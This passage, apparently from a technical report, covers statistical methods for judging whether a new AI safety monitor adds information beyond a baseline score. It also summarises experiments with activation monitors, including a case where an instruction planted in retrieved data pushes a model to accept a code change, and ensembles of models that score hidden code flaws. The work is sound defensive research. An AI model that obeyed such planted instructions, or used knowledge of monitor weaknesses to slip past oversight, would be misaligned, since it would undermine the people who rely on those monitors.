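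Adding bins can increase the bias. Liu gives an example in which the bias rises and falls as the number of bins grows, because the outcome jumps at the midpoint of the range, which is a bin boundary only when the number of bins is even. The same happens with a monitor if the chance of a positive is 10% for baseline scores below 0.5 and 90% above. Two bins give a copy of B the correct AUC of 0.5, but three bins raise the mean AUC to 0.73 because the middle bin contains the jump.

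Finer bins also contain fewer cases. If the lowest of 20 bins holds 50 outputs, it contains 1.25 positives on average and has a 28% chance of containing none, which would leave its AUC undefined. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same difficulty in comparing treated and untreated people, where many small strata are likely to lack one of the two groups.

Taken to its limit, this approach sorts outputs by baseline score and pairs each with its neighbour. Among 1,000 outputs, this makes 500 pairs, of which about 167 contain one positive and one negative. A copy of B would rank the positive higher in about 50.15% of these on average, so the bias almost vanishes. But with 167 comparisons, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

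Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study tests that shuffle one variable's values within such small groups. They prove that groups of two cause at most a constant loss of power when the variables' joint distribution changes smoothly with the conditioning variable. Their bound on excess false alarms multiplies how much the distribution of M changes within a group by how much the distribution of the label changes, so it is enough for one of them to change slowly.

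When M is a copy of B, any difference in B, however small, is certain to change M's value, so the first quantity is always at its maximum. With neighbouring pairs, this bound is about 2, which guarantees nothing about an error rate, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Chen and colleagues have another bound, for statistics that add up over groups, which shrinks to zero here as the sample grows, but only slowly.

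If the bins were fine enough, the baseline B would have an AUC of 0.5 within each of them. In the example, B's within-bin AUCs are exactly the same as M's, from 0.567 to 0.685. The bins are therefore too coarse, and M's AUCs may come entirely from the differences in B that remain within bins. This check is easy, and evaluators who report within-bin AUCs for a new monitor should also report them for the baseline. Subtracting B's AUC from M's is not a valid correction, because a monitor with real information of its own could have within-bin AUCs similar to those of a noisy copy of B, which would be lower than B's in every bin.

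**Adjusting for B inside bins.** The evaluator can instead fit two logistic regressions in each bin, one on the exact baseline score B and one on B and M. If M is a copy of B, adding it gains nothing, because any weight on M could equally go on B. If M is B plus independent noise, its best weight is exactly zero, even when the regression on B fits poorly. If M is a curved function of B, it is redundant but could show a small gain by correcting a poor fit in B. Adding a squared term in B to both regressions makes this less likely.

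All three remedies are meant to measure the gain over a good predictor that uses the exact baseline score, which is the right measure for a user who has that score. If a system records only which fifth an output's score fell in, the figures for coarse bins are correct, and the exact score would add 0.019 bits to what that user already has.

### Information that changes no decision

In the last example, accuracy, a fourth measure, shows no improvement, though nothing is wrong with the other three. Given the baseline, every output has a 10% chance of being positive. M divides the outputs into halves, one with a 5% chance and the other with a 15% chance. Among 1,000 outputs, the higher-chance half contains 75 positives and 425 negatives, and the lower-chance half contains 25 positives and 475 negatives.

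The conditional mutual information is the entropy at 10% minus the average of the entropies at 5% and 15%, which is 0.469 − 0.448 = 0.021 bits. M's AUC is (1 + 0.750 − 0.472)/2 = 0.639. The baseline gives every output the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 and the stack's AUC equals M's. The ensemble gain is 0.639 − 0.5 = 0.139.

At a threshold of 50%, a user flags nothing with or without M, because a rise from 10% to 15% is still far short of the threshold. The accuracy therefore stays at 90%.

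Other thresholds give different results. Someone who flags outputs above a risk threshold t is in effect treating the harm of one false positive as t/(1 − t) times the benefit of one true positive. The table uses this ratio to calculate the gain in net benefit from adding M, per 1,000 outputs, in units of one true positive.

| Threshold | Flagged without M | Flagged with M | Gain from M |
|---|---|---|---|
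| 3% | all | all | 0 |
| 8% | all | higher half | 16.3 |
| 10% | all or none (equally good) | higher half | 27.8 |
| 12% | none | higher half | 17.0 |
| 20% | none | none | 0 |
| 50% | none | none | 0 |

At 8%, the user can stop flagging the lower half with M, which loses 25 true positives but avoids 475 false positives. At 12%, the user starts flagging the higher half with M. M is worth nothing below 5% or above 15%, and it is worth most at 10%, where the baseline leaves the user undecided.

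*A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection* (2014) points out that a feature with less information about a class than another can still give a lower error rate. Suppose another monitor flags 10 of the 1,000 outputs, 6 of them positive. It adds only 0.011 bits, about half of what M adds, and its AUC is 0.528. But most of the outputs it flags are positive, so classifying all 10 as positive raises accuracy from 90% to 90.2%.

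Mutual information does not weight errors by their consequences. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) presents this as a form of objectivity, but notes that minimizing risk or error, as Bayesian classifiers do, is closer to most users' goals. For a decision at a known threshold, net benefit at that threshold is the better measure.

Many reviewers have no fixed threshold and read as many of the highest-ranked outputs as they have time for. If they can read 100 of the 1,000, they would find 10 positives on average without M and 15 with it. For them, the ensemble gain reflects a real improvement that accuracy does not show.

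M's information could also change decisions later, if M is combined with other monitors. An output in the higher half has a likelihood ratio of 0.750/0.472 = 1.59. If five monitors like M were independent among positives and among negatives, an output in the higher half on all five would have a 53% chance of being positive, enough to cross a threshold of 50%. Discarding each monitor because it changed no decision on its own would rule out this combined effect.

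### Causes and symptoms

The measures can also appear to conflict when the baseline is already nearly perfect, when the monitor cancels the baseline's noise, or when the base rate is low.

| Cause | Symptom | Check | Measure to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| M changes direction between strata | Mean within-stratum AUC near 0.5 and no gain from an additive stack, but positive information | AUC of each stratum separately; a stack with an interaction | Conditional mutual information, then the separate AUCs |
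| Positives at both ends of M's scale | AUC near 0.5 in every stratum, with a ROC curve that crosses the diagonal | Plot the curve; add a squared term in M | Gain of a flexible stack on new cases |
| Coarse strata | M's AUC falls towards 0.5 as bins narrow | The baseline's own AUC within the bins | Gain over a good predictor from the exact baseline score |
| Risks stay on one side of the threshold | Positive information and AUC gain, but unchanged accuracy | Vary the threshold | Net benefit at the threshold in use, or positives found within the review budget |
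| Nearly perfect baseline | High within-stratum AUC, but tiny gain in AUC | Compare the ROC curves at low false positive rates | Positives caught at the false positive rate in use |
| M cancels the baseline's noise | Within-stratum AUC below 0.5 | Allow negative weights in the stack | Ensemble gain |
| Rare positives | Very few bits, despite a good AUC | Divide by the remaining uncertainty, H(Y\|B) | Positives caught at the false positive rate in use |

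## Estimating and testing added information from finite data

The constructed cases used exact probabilities, but an evaluator has only a sample of labeled outputs. Chance patterns in a sample can make a redundant monitor look informative. The size of this effect depends mostly on how many quantities the evaluator estimates and how many labeled outputs the sample contains.

### Binned counts

The simplest way to estimate I(Y;M|B) is to divide both scores into bins, count the positives and negatives in every combination of bins, and put the observed shares into the formula H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,M). This is called a plug-in estimate. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, warn that plug-in estimates can be substantially biased in finite samples, especially when there are many categories.

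For a redundant monitor, the estimate of added information is biased upward. Suppose a baseline bin contains 20 outputs, each with a 50% chance of being positive, and M splits them into two groups of ten. If one group happens to contain six positives and the other four, the estimated entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.971 bits, so M appears to provide 0.029 bits, whichever group has more positives. An even split gives an estimate of zero and no split gives a negative one, so errors from different samples cannot cancel.

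The average error has a simple approximation. If M is redundant, the plug-in estimate in nats multiplied by 2N, where N is the number of cases, has approximately a chi-square distribution. The mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom. With ten bins for B, ten for M and a binary label, there are 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 degrees of freedom, because the shares of positives in M's ten bins can differ from each other in nine ways within each baseline bin. With 1,000 cases, a redundant monitor therefore appears to carry about

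90/2,000 = 0.045 nats, or 0.065 bits.

This is more than the 0.056 bits that M really adds in the running example. That example has only two strata and a yes-or-no flag, so it has 2 degrees of freedom and a bias of 0.001 nats.

Subtracting the 0.045 nats removes most of the bias but none of the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.007 nats. The approximation is also poor when the combinations of bins contain few cases. Here they contain an average of ten cases each, of which 1.4 are positive if 14% of outputs are positive. When B and M are strongly correlated, many combinations are empty and subtracting 0.045 overcorrects.

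Using fewer bins reduces this bias but makes the strata coarser. With five bins for each score, the bias falls to 0.010 nats (0.014 bits), but an exact copy of the baseline in the earlier example then has 0.019 bits of real information beyond the bin number. Twenty bins reduce that information to 0.002 bits but raise the bias to 0.19 nats (0.27 bits) by the same formula, though the formula is hardly reliable with 2.5 cases per combination.

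*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures using Multi-Dimensional Adaptive Histograms* (2021) adapts the histogram bins to the data. One of its tests used variables that were continuous in half the cases and either 1 or −1 in the other half. The adaptive estimate was too high in small samples but soon converged to the true value, while two estimators not designed for such mixtures were still clearly biased with 1,000 cases. Monitor scores can be such mixtures, for instance when a monitor gives most outputs exactly zero and the rest a graded score.

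### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins. Mesner and Shalizi's version takes each case in turn and finds the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, measured on the label, B and M together. It then counts the cases within that distance on B alone (n_B), on B and the label (n_YB), and on B and M (n_MB). The case contributes

ψ(k) − ψ(n_YB) − ψ(n_MB) + ψ(n_B),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large counts. The estimate is the average contribution. When several cases tie at the kth distance, the method counts all of them and uses logarithms.

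Suppose k is 7, and 40 cases have an output on B close to that of a given case. Of these, 20 also have the same label as the given case and 14 have a similar M. If the label and M were unrelated among these 40 cases, about 20 × 14/40 = 7 would match on both. The actual number is also 7, so the contribution is about zero. If only 10 had a similar M, the expected number would be 5, and finding 7 would contribute about ln(7/5) = 0.34 nats.

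Mesner and Shalizi prove that, under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. They also simulated 100 datasets at each of ten sample sizes from 100 to 1,000. In one simulation, an insect lays eggs at a random rate, and the number of surviving offspring depends on that rate only through the number of eggs. Once the number of eggs is known, the rate adds no information about the survivors, just as a redundant monitor adds none to its baseline. They report that their estimator did better than similar ones at every sample size across their four simulations.

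The method has drawbacks for evaluating monitors. The distribution of the estimate is unknown, so the method provides no standard error or test. By default, it also replaces negative estimates with zero, which makes the average positive for a redundant monitor. An evaluator should therefore keep the negative values. The estimate tends to zero as the number of conditioning variables grows, which matters little with one baseline score but could hide a real contribution with thirty. Multiplying M by 100 changes which cases are neighbours, although it does not change the true information. Converting both scores to ranks first removes this dependence on scale.

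### The gain in log loss

The third approach is to fit a model of B and a stack of B and M, and compare their log losses. Let L_B and L_BM be the two average losses in nats, measured on the cases used for fitting. A model's log-likelihood, ℓ, is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the true labels, which is −N times its average log loss. The likelihood-ratio statistic, LR, is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, so

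LR = 2(ℓ_BM − ℓ_B) = 2N(L_B − L_BM), and

LR/(2N) = L_B − L_BM.

The standard test for an added variable uses the in-sample gain in log loss, rescaled. The plug-in estimate of conditional mutual information is the unscaled gain for a model with a separate probability for every combination of bins.

The in-sample gain cannot be negative, because maximum likelihood minimizes loss on the fitting cases and the stack can reproduce the baseline model by giving M a weight of zero. If M is redundant and the baseline model is correct, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom, where q is the number of weights added for M. The average in-sample gain is then about q/(2N).

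The gain on held-out cases can be negative, because a weight fitted to a chance pattern makes predictions worse where the pattern is absent. For a redundant monitor, the average held-out gain is about −q/(2n), where n is the number of training cases. The table assumes 1,000 cases and five-fold cross-fitting, so each model trains on 800 cases and predicts the other 200.

| Stack | Weights added for M | Mean in-sample gain, nats | Mean held-out gain, nats |
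|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, M only | 1 | 0.0005 | −0.0006 |
| Logistic, M, M² and BM | 3 | 0.0015 | −0.0019 |
| Ten bins for each score | 90 | 0.045 | −0.056 |

The last row shows that a very flexible stack can lose on average even with cross-fitting. M adds 0.039 nats in the running example, but a penalty of 0.056 nats would turn that gain into a loss. The penalty would be infinite if a combination of bins had no positives in training but one in testing, so the probabilities need some smoothing. A cross-fitted gain below zero is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless the stack is small for the amount of data. With one to three extra weights, the penalty is negligible here.

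For two scores, the cross-fitted difference is usually the best of the three estimators. It measures usable information for a family that the monitor's user could deploy, and an evaluator can calculate its standard error from the differences in loss on each case. For the ideal stack in the running example, the estimate is 0.056 bits with a standard error of 0.012 bits, which gives a 95% interval of 0.032 to 0.079 bits. Errors in fitting would widen the interval somewhat.

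Neither the likelihood-ratio test nor cross-fitting would detect a false gain caused by a badly fitted baseline, such as a linear model of length in the chest X-ray data.

### The dispute over AUC tests

Medical researchers often test a new marker twice, once for its weight in a regression model and once for the increase in AUC. The results can conflict. Vickers and colleagues cite a study in which body mass index was a significant predictor of high-grade prostate cancer after adjustment for the established markers (p = 0.001), but adding it raised the AUC only from 0.718 to 0.725 (p = 0.6). The two tests have the same null hypothesis in the ideal case, so at least one of them must be performing badly.

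To find out which, Vickers and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets for each of many settings. Each dataset had 500 patients, half of them positive, and two normally distributed markers, one established and one new, each with a standard deviation of 1. For each dataset they fitted logistic regressions with and without the new marker and compared them with the likelihood-ratio test. They also compared the two models' AUCs on the same patients with the test of DeLong and colleagues, the usual test for two AUCs. The table gives the share of datasets with p below 0.05 when the markers were uncorrelated. Separation is the difference between the class means in standard deviations.

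| Separation, established marker | Separation, new marker | Likelihood-ratio test | AUC test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 61.3% | 19.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 59.5% | 9.6% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 90.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 90.5% | 35.9% |

A test at the 5% level should reject in 5% of datasets when the new marker is useless. Across all settings, the likelihood-ratio test rejected in 4.3% to 5.9% of them, and the AUC test in at most 0.6%. The AUC test was also much worse at detecting useful markers, particularly when the established marker was informative, while the likelihood-ratio test's ability to detect them hardly depended on the established marker. The AUC test's weakness with an informative established marker fits the normal model described earlier, in which a new marker with a separation of 0.3 raises the AUC by 0.084 over a useless baseline but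 by only 0.034 over one with a separation of 0.3.

The AUC test fails here partly because it treats the two sets of scores as fixed measurements, although both come from models fitted to the same patients. A more fundamental problem arises when the new marker is useless. The best ranking then gives it no weight, so adding a small weight changes the expected AUC only in proportion to the square of that weight. As a result, the difference between the AUCs is much smaller than the test assumes and does not follow a normal distribution. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) cites a proof by Demler and colleagues that the difference is degenerate in this sense for nested models, where one model contains all the variables of the other.

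Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that Vickers and colleagues had misused DeLong's test, which compares two already trained and frozen models on new cases. Vickers and colleagues refitted both models for every dataset and scored them on their own training cases. In 20,000 simulated test sets with two fixed scores of equal AUC, the test rejected equality in close to the intended 5% of them.

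Their reply also distinguishes the hypotheses behind the two tests. The likelihood-ratio test evaluates whether M would improve a model trained on unlimited data. DeLong's test, used properly, evaluates whether a particular fitted stack has a higher AUC than a particular fitted baseline. A stack trained on little data can be worse than the baseline even when M is informative.

The likelihood-ratio test rejected the null hypothesis too often in small samples when Chen, Samuelson and colleagues added a useless marker to 15 existing ones. An exact F test for normally distributed markers avoided this problem. The likelihood-ratio test's excess rejections should be much milder with a single baseline score.

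The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both reject the AUC test on training data, and Vickers and colleagues call for cross-validated or independent data when researchers use ROC curves to describe a model. Their advice to use one test for whether a marker adds anything is sound, and the likelihood-ratio test is a good default. But this advice does not help a developer decide whether to deploy a trained stack. DeLong's test on new cases is appropriate for that decision, and the size of the gain matters more than its p-value.

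### Intervals for the gain

In *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, Enserro and Miller (2025) studied confidence intervals for such gains. They simulated 1,000 datasets per setting, with event rates of 10% and 50% and samples of 300 and 2,000. The established marker had an AUC of about 0.7, and the added markers ranged from useless to strong. When the added marker was useless, the estimated AUC gains were skewed to the right, so intervals based on the normal distribution were unreliable. Those intervals were suitable only for markers with at least a moderate effect.

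They recommend the percentile bootstrap. An analyst draws cases at random with replacement, recalculates the gain, repeats this about 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For AUC gains, 56% of these intervals had coverage between 94% and 96%, compared with 50% for the bias-corrected bootstrap. No other method without bias correction did better. With a useless marker, coverage was too high under every method, so the intervals were cautious. But the estimated gains were biased upwards, especially in smaller samples, and a percentile interval does not remove that bias, so evaluators should apply the bootstrap to cross-fitted gains.

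### A significant marker with a small gain

A low p-value does not guarantee a useful gain, as a study of hip fractures shows. Jeong, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture*, analyzed 3,752 patients aged 65 or over, 448 of whom had a fracture. A T-score is a bone density measured in standard deviations from the average for young adults. The baseline model used the T-score of the whole hip and 12 other variables, and had an AUC of 0.851. The new marker, the T-score of the whole hip minus that of the femoral neck (the narrow part below the joint), had an AUC of 0.547 on its own.

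Adding the marker gave p < 0.001 in the likelihood-ratio test. The AUC rose by 0.005 when the model gave the marker a linear effect and by 0.009 when it allowed a nonlinear effect. Jeong and colleagues do not report the test statistics, but these can be calculated from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which equals −2ℓ plus 2 for each fitted weight. The AIC fell by 30.8 with one added weight and by 45.8 with three, so the likelihood-ratio statistics were 32.8 and 51.8. Dividing by 2N = 7,504 gives in-sample gains of 0.0044 and 0.0069 nats, or 0.006 and 0.010 bits, per patient. These gains are about 1.6% and 2.5% of the baseline model's log loss.

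The statistic of 32.8 is far above the 3.84 needed for p < 0.05 with one added weight because it is a sum over thousands of patients. With 375 patients and the same gain per patient, it would be about 3.3, which is not significant.

Jeong and colleagues also estimated the AUC gain by cross-validation. It was again 0.005, with a 95% range across folds of −0.009 to 0.014, and they conclude that the gain is "not demonstrably non-zero out-of-sample". That is probably too cautious, because each fold contains only about 90 fractures, so the gain varies widely between folds, and the average gain is less uncertain than the gain in any one fold. Their judgement that the gain is too small to be of much practical use is more convincing.

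The result also depends heavily on the baseline. For patients with the same whole-hip T-score, knowing the difference is equivalent to knowing the femoral neck's T-score. Clinical guidelines already tell doctors to use the lowest T-score among several sites. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the whole-hip score with this lowest score, the marker's odds ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.04 and the likelihood-ratio test gave p = 0.66. The marker adds to a baseline that few doctors following the guidelines would use, and there is little sign that it adds to the one they do use. (An association remained in the subgroup with the weakest hips, which the study treats only as a hypothesis.)

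### Limits on testing conditional independence

All these tests rely on a model of how the label depends on B. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test of redundancy can be useful without some such assumption when B is continuous. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which M is redundant, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which M is not redundant. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random in 5% of cases. The result holds for any sample size, even when the label is binary.

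The proof stores M in the last digits of B. Suppose an output has a baseline score of 0.7312 and a new monitor score of 0.58, and the baseline score is changed to 0.73120000000058. The change is far too small to affect any practical test, but anyone who knows B exactly now also knows M, so M is redundant in the altered distribution, whatever it contributed before. A test that rejects in the original distribution will almost always reject in the altered one too, where rejecting is an error. To cover tests that are sensitive to such tiny changes, the full proof considers many different ways of storing M in B.

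The theorem does not apply when B takes only a few values. An evaluator can then test whether M and the label are independent within each stratum of B and combine the results. For a continuous baseline score, the evaluator has to rule out distributions such as the altered one, usually by assuming that the chance of a positive changes smoothly with B. This assumption is plausible for a classifier's probability. It may fail for word count if a system cuts responses off at 500 words, because a response cut off at 500 may be much more likely to contain an error than one that ended at 490.

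Shah and Peters propose a test that makes the necessary assumptions easier to judge. It has three steps:

1. Predict the label from B and predict M from B, with any regression methods.
2. For each case, multiply the two prediction errors: R = (Y − predicted Y) × (M − predicted M).
3. Calculate T = √N × (mean of R)/(standard deviation of R). If M is redundant, T has approximately a standard normal distribution.

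For this to hold, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages given B, must shrink faster than 1/N. Neither regression has to be especially accurate, because a good fit in one can make up for a poor fit in the other.

In the running example, the mean of R is 0.15 in the high stratum, zero in the low stratum, and 0.03 overall. The standard deviation is 0.123, so T = 7.7, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

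The test can detect a monitor only if the average of R differs from zero. In the citation example, where M changes direction between strata, the averages of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel. When positives lie at both ends of M's scale, the average is zero in every stratum. Shah and Peters describe a version that uses the largest |T| among several transformed variables, which here could be M, M² and M × B. That version would detect both cases, provided the evaluator chooses the transformations without looking at the data.

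### Shuffling the new monitor's scores

When B has few values, an evaluator can avoid large-sample approximations by shuffling. If M is redundant, exchanging the M scores of two outputs in the same stratum gives a dataset that was equally likely to occur. The evaluator calculates a measure of added value, shuffles M within each stratum 999 times, and recalculates the measure each time, refitting any models. The p-value is

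(1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data) / 1,000.

The test can use any measure, even a biased one, because the shuffled datasets have the same bias. With ten bins for each score, shuffled monitors would also appear to carry about 0.045 nats. In the high stratum of the running example, M flags 80 positives. Shuffling its 100 flags among the 200 outputs would flag 50 positives on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

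With a continuous baseline score, the evaluator must shuffle within bins, and the p-value is no longer exact. If M is a copy of B, a test based on within-bin AUC would wrongly reject the null when the bins are coarse. A test based on the stack's in-sample gain over a model of the exact baseline score would not reject it, because the copy's gain is zero and no shuffle can produce a smaller gain.

### Several outputs from the same task

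The standard errors and tests described so far assume independent cases, but evaluation sets often contain many outputs from the same task, such as 20 answers to one question or 50 attacks built from one template. A monitor that does well on one of these outputs tends to do well on the others, so the dataset provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

If every task has m outputs and the gains of two outputs from the same task have a correlation of r, the variance of the average gain is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the outputs were independent. For 50 tasks with 20 outputs each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the average over the 1,000 outputs is only as precise as an average over about 208 independent ones. In the running example, the 95% interval for M's contribution would widen from 0.032–0.079 bits to 0.005–0.106 bits.

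The bootstrap can allow for this by resampling tasks instead of outputs. Each resample draws 50 tasks with replacement and keeps all the outputs from each. If only eight of the tasks contain any positives, the resulting interval will still be unreliable.

Cross-fitting also has to keep each task in a single fold. Otherwise a stack can learn from some answers to a question that it tends to produce errors, and use that to score the remaining answers. The estimate of what M adds would then include its ability to identify the question.

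Shuffling individual M scores across tasks gives p-values that are too small if both M and the label vary by task. Shuffling within each task avoids this, but tests whether M adds information beyond both B and the task's identity. A monitor that only identifies difficult tasks would fail that test even if it were useful in deployment, where tasks are new. When tasks have equal numbers of outputs and similar baseline scores, the evaluator can instead swap whole sets of M scores between tasks.

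### A procedure for one dataset

1. Before looking at M's results, write down the baseline score that users will have, the false positive rate or review budget they will work with, the terms in the stack, and the one test of redundancy to be used.
2. Count the positives and the tasks that contain them. A common rule of thumb allows one fitted weight for every ten positives, so 140 positives are enough for a stack with B, B², M, M² and BM.
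3. Assign whole tasks to five folds. On four of them, fit a comparator with B and B² and a stack with the same terms plus those involving M. Predict the labels in the fifth fold, and rotate.
4. Calculate the held-out gain in log loss in bits and as a share of the comparator's loss. Calculate the gain in AUC within each fold and average it, because predictions from different folds come from different models. Count the extra positives caught at the chosen false positive rate.
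5. Resample tasks to get an interval for each gain. Keep every copy of a task in the fold that the original was in, so that no task is in both the training and the test data.
6. Carry out the chosen test. The likelihood-ratio test is suitable if cases are independent and the comparator fits well. If B has few values or cases are clustered, shuffle M in a way that respects the strata and the tasks.
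7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with two artificial monitors, one a copy of B with random noise added and the other M shuffled within strata. Neither should show a clear gain. If one does, look for a task split between folds or a comparator that fits poorly.
8. Plot M's ROC curve in each stratum, and report the baseline's own AUC there beside M's. If the curves suggest different terms for the stack, test those terms on new data.
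9. If the test set has more positives than deployment will, weight the cases to match the expected numbers in each stratum and recalculate the gains.
10. Report the intervals, not just whether they include zero. An interval of −0.002 to 0.003 bits is good evidence that M adds almost nothing to this baseline for this kind of stack. An interval of −0.02 to 0.08 bits is compatible with a contribution larger than M's in the running example, and the evaluator needs more tasks to settle the matter.

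## Experiments that vary monitor access and panel membership

A sample of labeled outputs can show that a monitor adds information, but not where that information comes from. To find out, researchers can change what the monitor can read while keeping its design fixed, or change which monitors they combine while keeping the cases fixed.

### A signal that is absent from the text

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a language model's activations. Each monitor is a small set of extra weights attached to the model. These weights switch on only after an interaction has ended. The monitor then answers a yes-or-no question about the interaction, using the internal states that the model stored during it.

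If such monitors added little, it might be because they could not read the activations. Oldfield and colleagues therefore began with a positive control, a test in which only the activations contain the answer. They picked a random direction in the activations of Qwen3-14B and added a vector along it, with a positive or negative sign, at the position of the model's answer. The label is the sign, which is chosen at random, so the text contains no information about it, and even a perfect reader of the text would have an AUC of 0.5 on average. The activation monitors learned to identify the sign.

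In this control, the text carries zero bits about the label and the activations carry up to 1 bit. Gao's result that activations add nothing to a complete record does not apply, because the injection makes the activations depend on something outside the record. But the signal is easy to detect because the injected vector is the same in every case. The control shows that the monitors can read activations, but it is weak evidence of how well they would find a signal that had not been deliberately injected.

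### Original and altered contexts

The main experiment tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. The target model answered a two-choice question with and without a hint towards one answer. A case is positive if the model gave the hinted answer only with the hint, and negative if it gave that answer both times. In one task, the model judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and the hint was an opinion the user volunteered. In the other, the model decided whether to accept a proposed code change, and the hint was an instruction in the retrieved data to accept it. Four models did the first task, and the two smaller ones also did the second.

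Oldfield and colleagues then replayed each interaction in three altered forms. The first reworded the text. The second kept the wording but put the whole conversation in a single user message. The third left the conversation unchanged but added a system prompt telling the model that it was seeing a replay. They trained a separate monitor on each form to predict the original run's label.

They also scored cases by the answer margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers in the original run. A narrow margin suggests the model might have answered differently without the hint. The last two columns of the table give the lead of the monitor trained on original activations, with 95% intervals.

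| Task and model | AUC, original activations | Lead over best altered context | Lead over answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes, Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.010 (0.003 to 0.018) | 0.046 (0.036 to 0.056) |
| Anecdotes, Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.019) | 0.013 (0.009 to 0.017) |
| Anecdotes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.98 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) | 0.043 (0.035 to 0.051) |
| Anecdotes, Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.009 (0.005 to 0.014) | 0.022 (0.015 to 0.029) |
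| Code changes, Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.019) | 0.385 (0.356 to 0.413) |
| Code changes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.80 | 0.009 (0.000 to 0.019) | −0.024 (−0.058 to 0.011) |

The original activations scored higher than all three altered contexts in every setting, usually by about 0.01. The largest lead over the best altered context was 0.014. The monitor using that altered context already ranks about 96% of pairs correctly, so the lead equals roughly a third of the pairs it gets wrong. Average precision rose from 0.90 to 0.93 for the same model, and from 0.85 to 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B.

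The intervals come from five runs on reshuffled data. Any two runs share about 80% of their training cases, so the runs are not independent and the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

Rewording reduced the monitors' performance on the anecdotes by between 0.067 and 0.102, much more than the other two changes did. Most of what a monitor needs is therefore in the exact words, and replaying them recovers it. The packed version of an anecdote contains every word of the original, so the remaining lead is a difference in usable information.

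Although the answer margin is a single number, it has an AUC of 0.96 for Qwen3-32B on the anecdotes. On the code changes, it is barely better than chance for Qwen3-14B (0.56) but slightly better than the trained monitor for Gemma-4-12B (0.82 against 0.80). Oldfield and colleagues suspect that a lack of data explains the Gemma result, as that setting has fewer than half as many examples as any other. A conclusion about what activation monitors add would therefore depend heavily on whether the model was Qwen3-14B or Gemma-4-12B.

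### Cases whose label changes under paraphrasing

In 13% to 17% of the anecdote test cases, the original and reworded versions have different labels. Oldfield and colleagues kept only cases in which the model followed the hint in both versions, so different labels mean that the rewording changed the answer the model gives without a hint.

All the predictors did worse on these cases. The AUC of the answer margin was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Monitors trained on original activations had the highest mean AUC for all four models, often with a much larger lead than on the full test set.

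Suppose the meaning of an anecdote fixes the chance p of a positive label, and the two versions get their labels independently. The original is then positive and the paraphrase negative with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. So whatever p is, the original is positive in exactly half of the cases where the labels differ. These cases are hard because a monitor that reads only the meaning would have an AUC of 0.5 on them. Anything above 0.5 has to come from the original wording or the original run.

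This makes the subset a clear test of access to the original. It is less useful as a guide to deployment, because finding such cases there would require running the model again on a paraphrase, with and without the hint. A user who could run the original with and without the hint would already know the label.

### The lead of one monitor and the gain from both

Oldfield and colleagues compared separate monitors and never stacked them, so none of these leads is an ensemble gain. An ideal stack of two monitors does at least as well as the better one, so a monitor that leads another by 0.01 would add at least 0.01 to it in such a stack, and possibly much more.

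Under the normal model, the gain from stacking two monitors depends on how correlated their scores are within each class. For example, a monitor trained on an altered context might have an AUC of 0.96, and one trained on the original activations an AUC of 0.97. If the correlation is 0.93, the first monitor adds nothing to the second, so the stack's AUC is 0.97, a gain of 0.01 over the first. If the correlation is 0.5, the stack's AUC is 0.982, a gain of 0.022 over the first.

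On the code changes, Gemma-4-12B's answer margin has an AUC of 0.82 and the monitor has an AUC of 0.80. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, a stack of the two would have an AUC of 0.845. The monitor would then add about 0.025 to the answer margin's AUC, even though its measured lead over the answer margin is −0.024. Fitting a stack to the two sets of scores would show the actual gain and take almost no extra work.

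### Score correlation and ensemble gain

One way to choose an ensemble's members is to look for monitors whose scores correlate weakly, in the hope that they catch different cases. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how well this works. In the experiment, 24 open language models scored 1,375 programs, 172 of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw.

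Jha measured skill by partial AUC, the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is at most 10%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and a random one gets 0.05. The monitors ranged from 0.028 to 0.803. For each of the 276 possible pairs, Jha averaged the two monitors' scores and computed the gain over the better monitor.

Across pairs of monitors, the correlation between the two monitors' scores on positive cases was almost unrelated to the gain (rank correlation +0.05).

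To explain this, Jha models the standardized score of monitor m on case i as

s_m(i) = λ_m d(i) + e_m(i).

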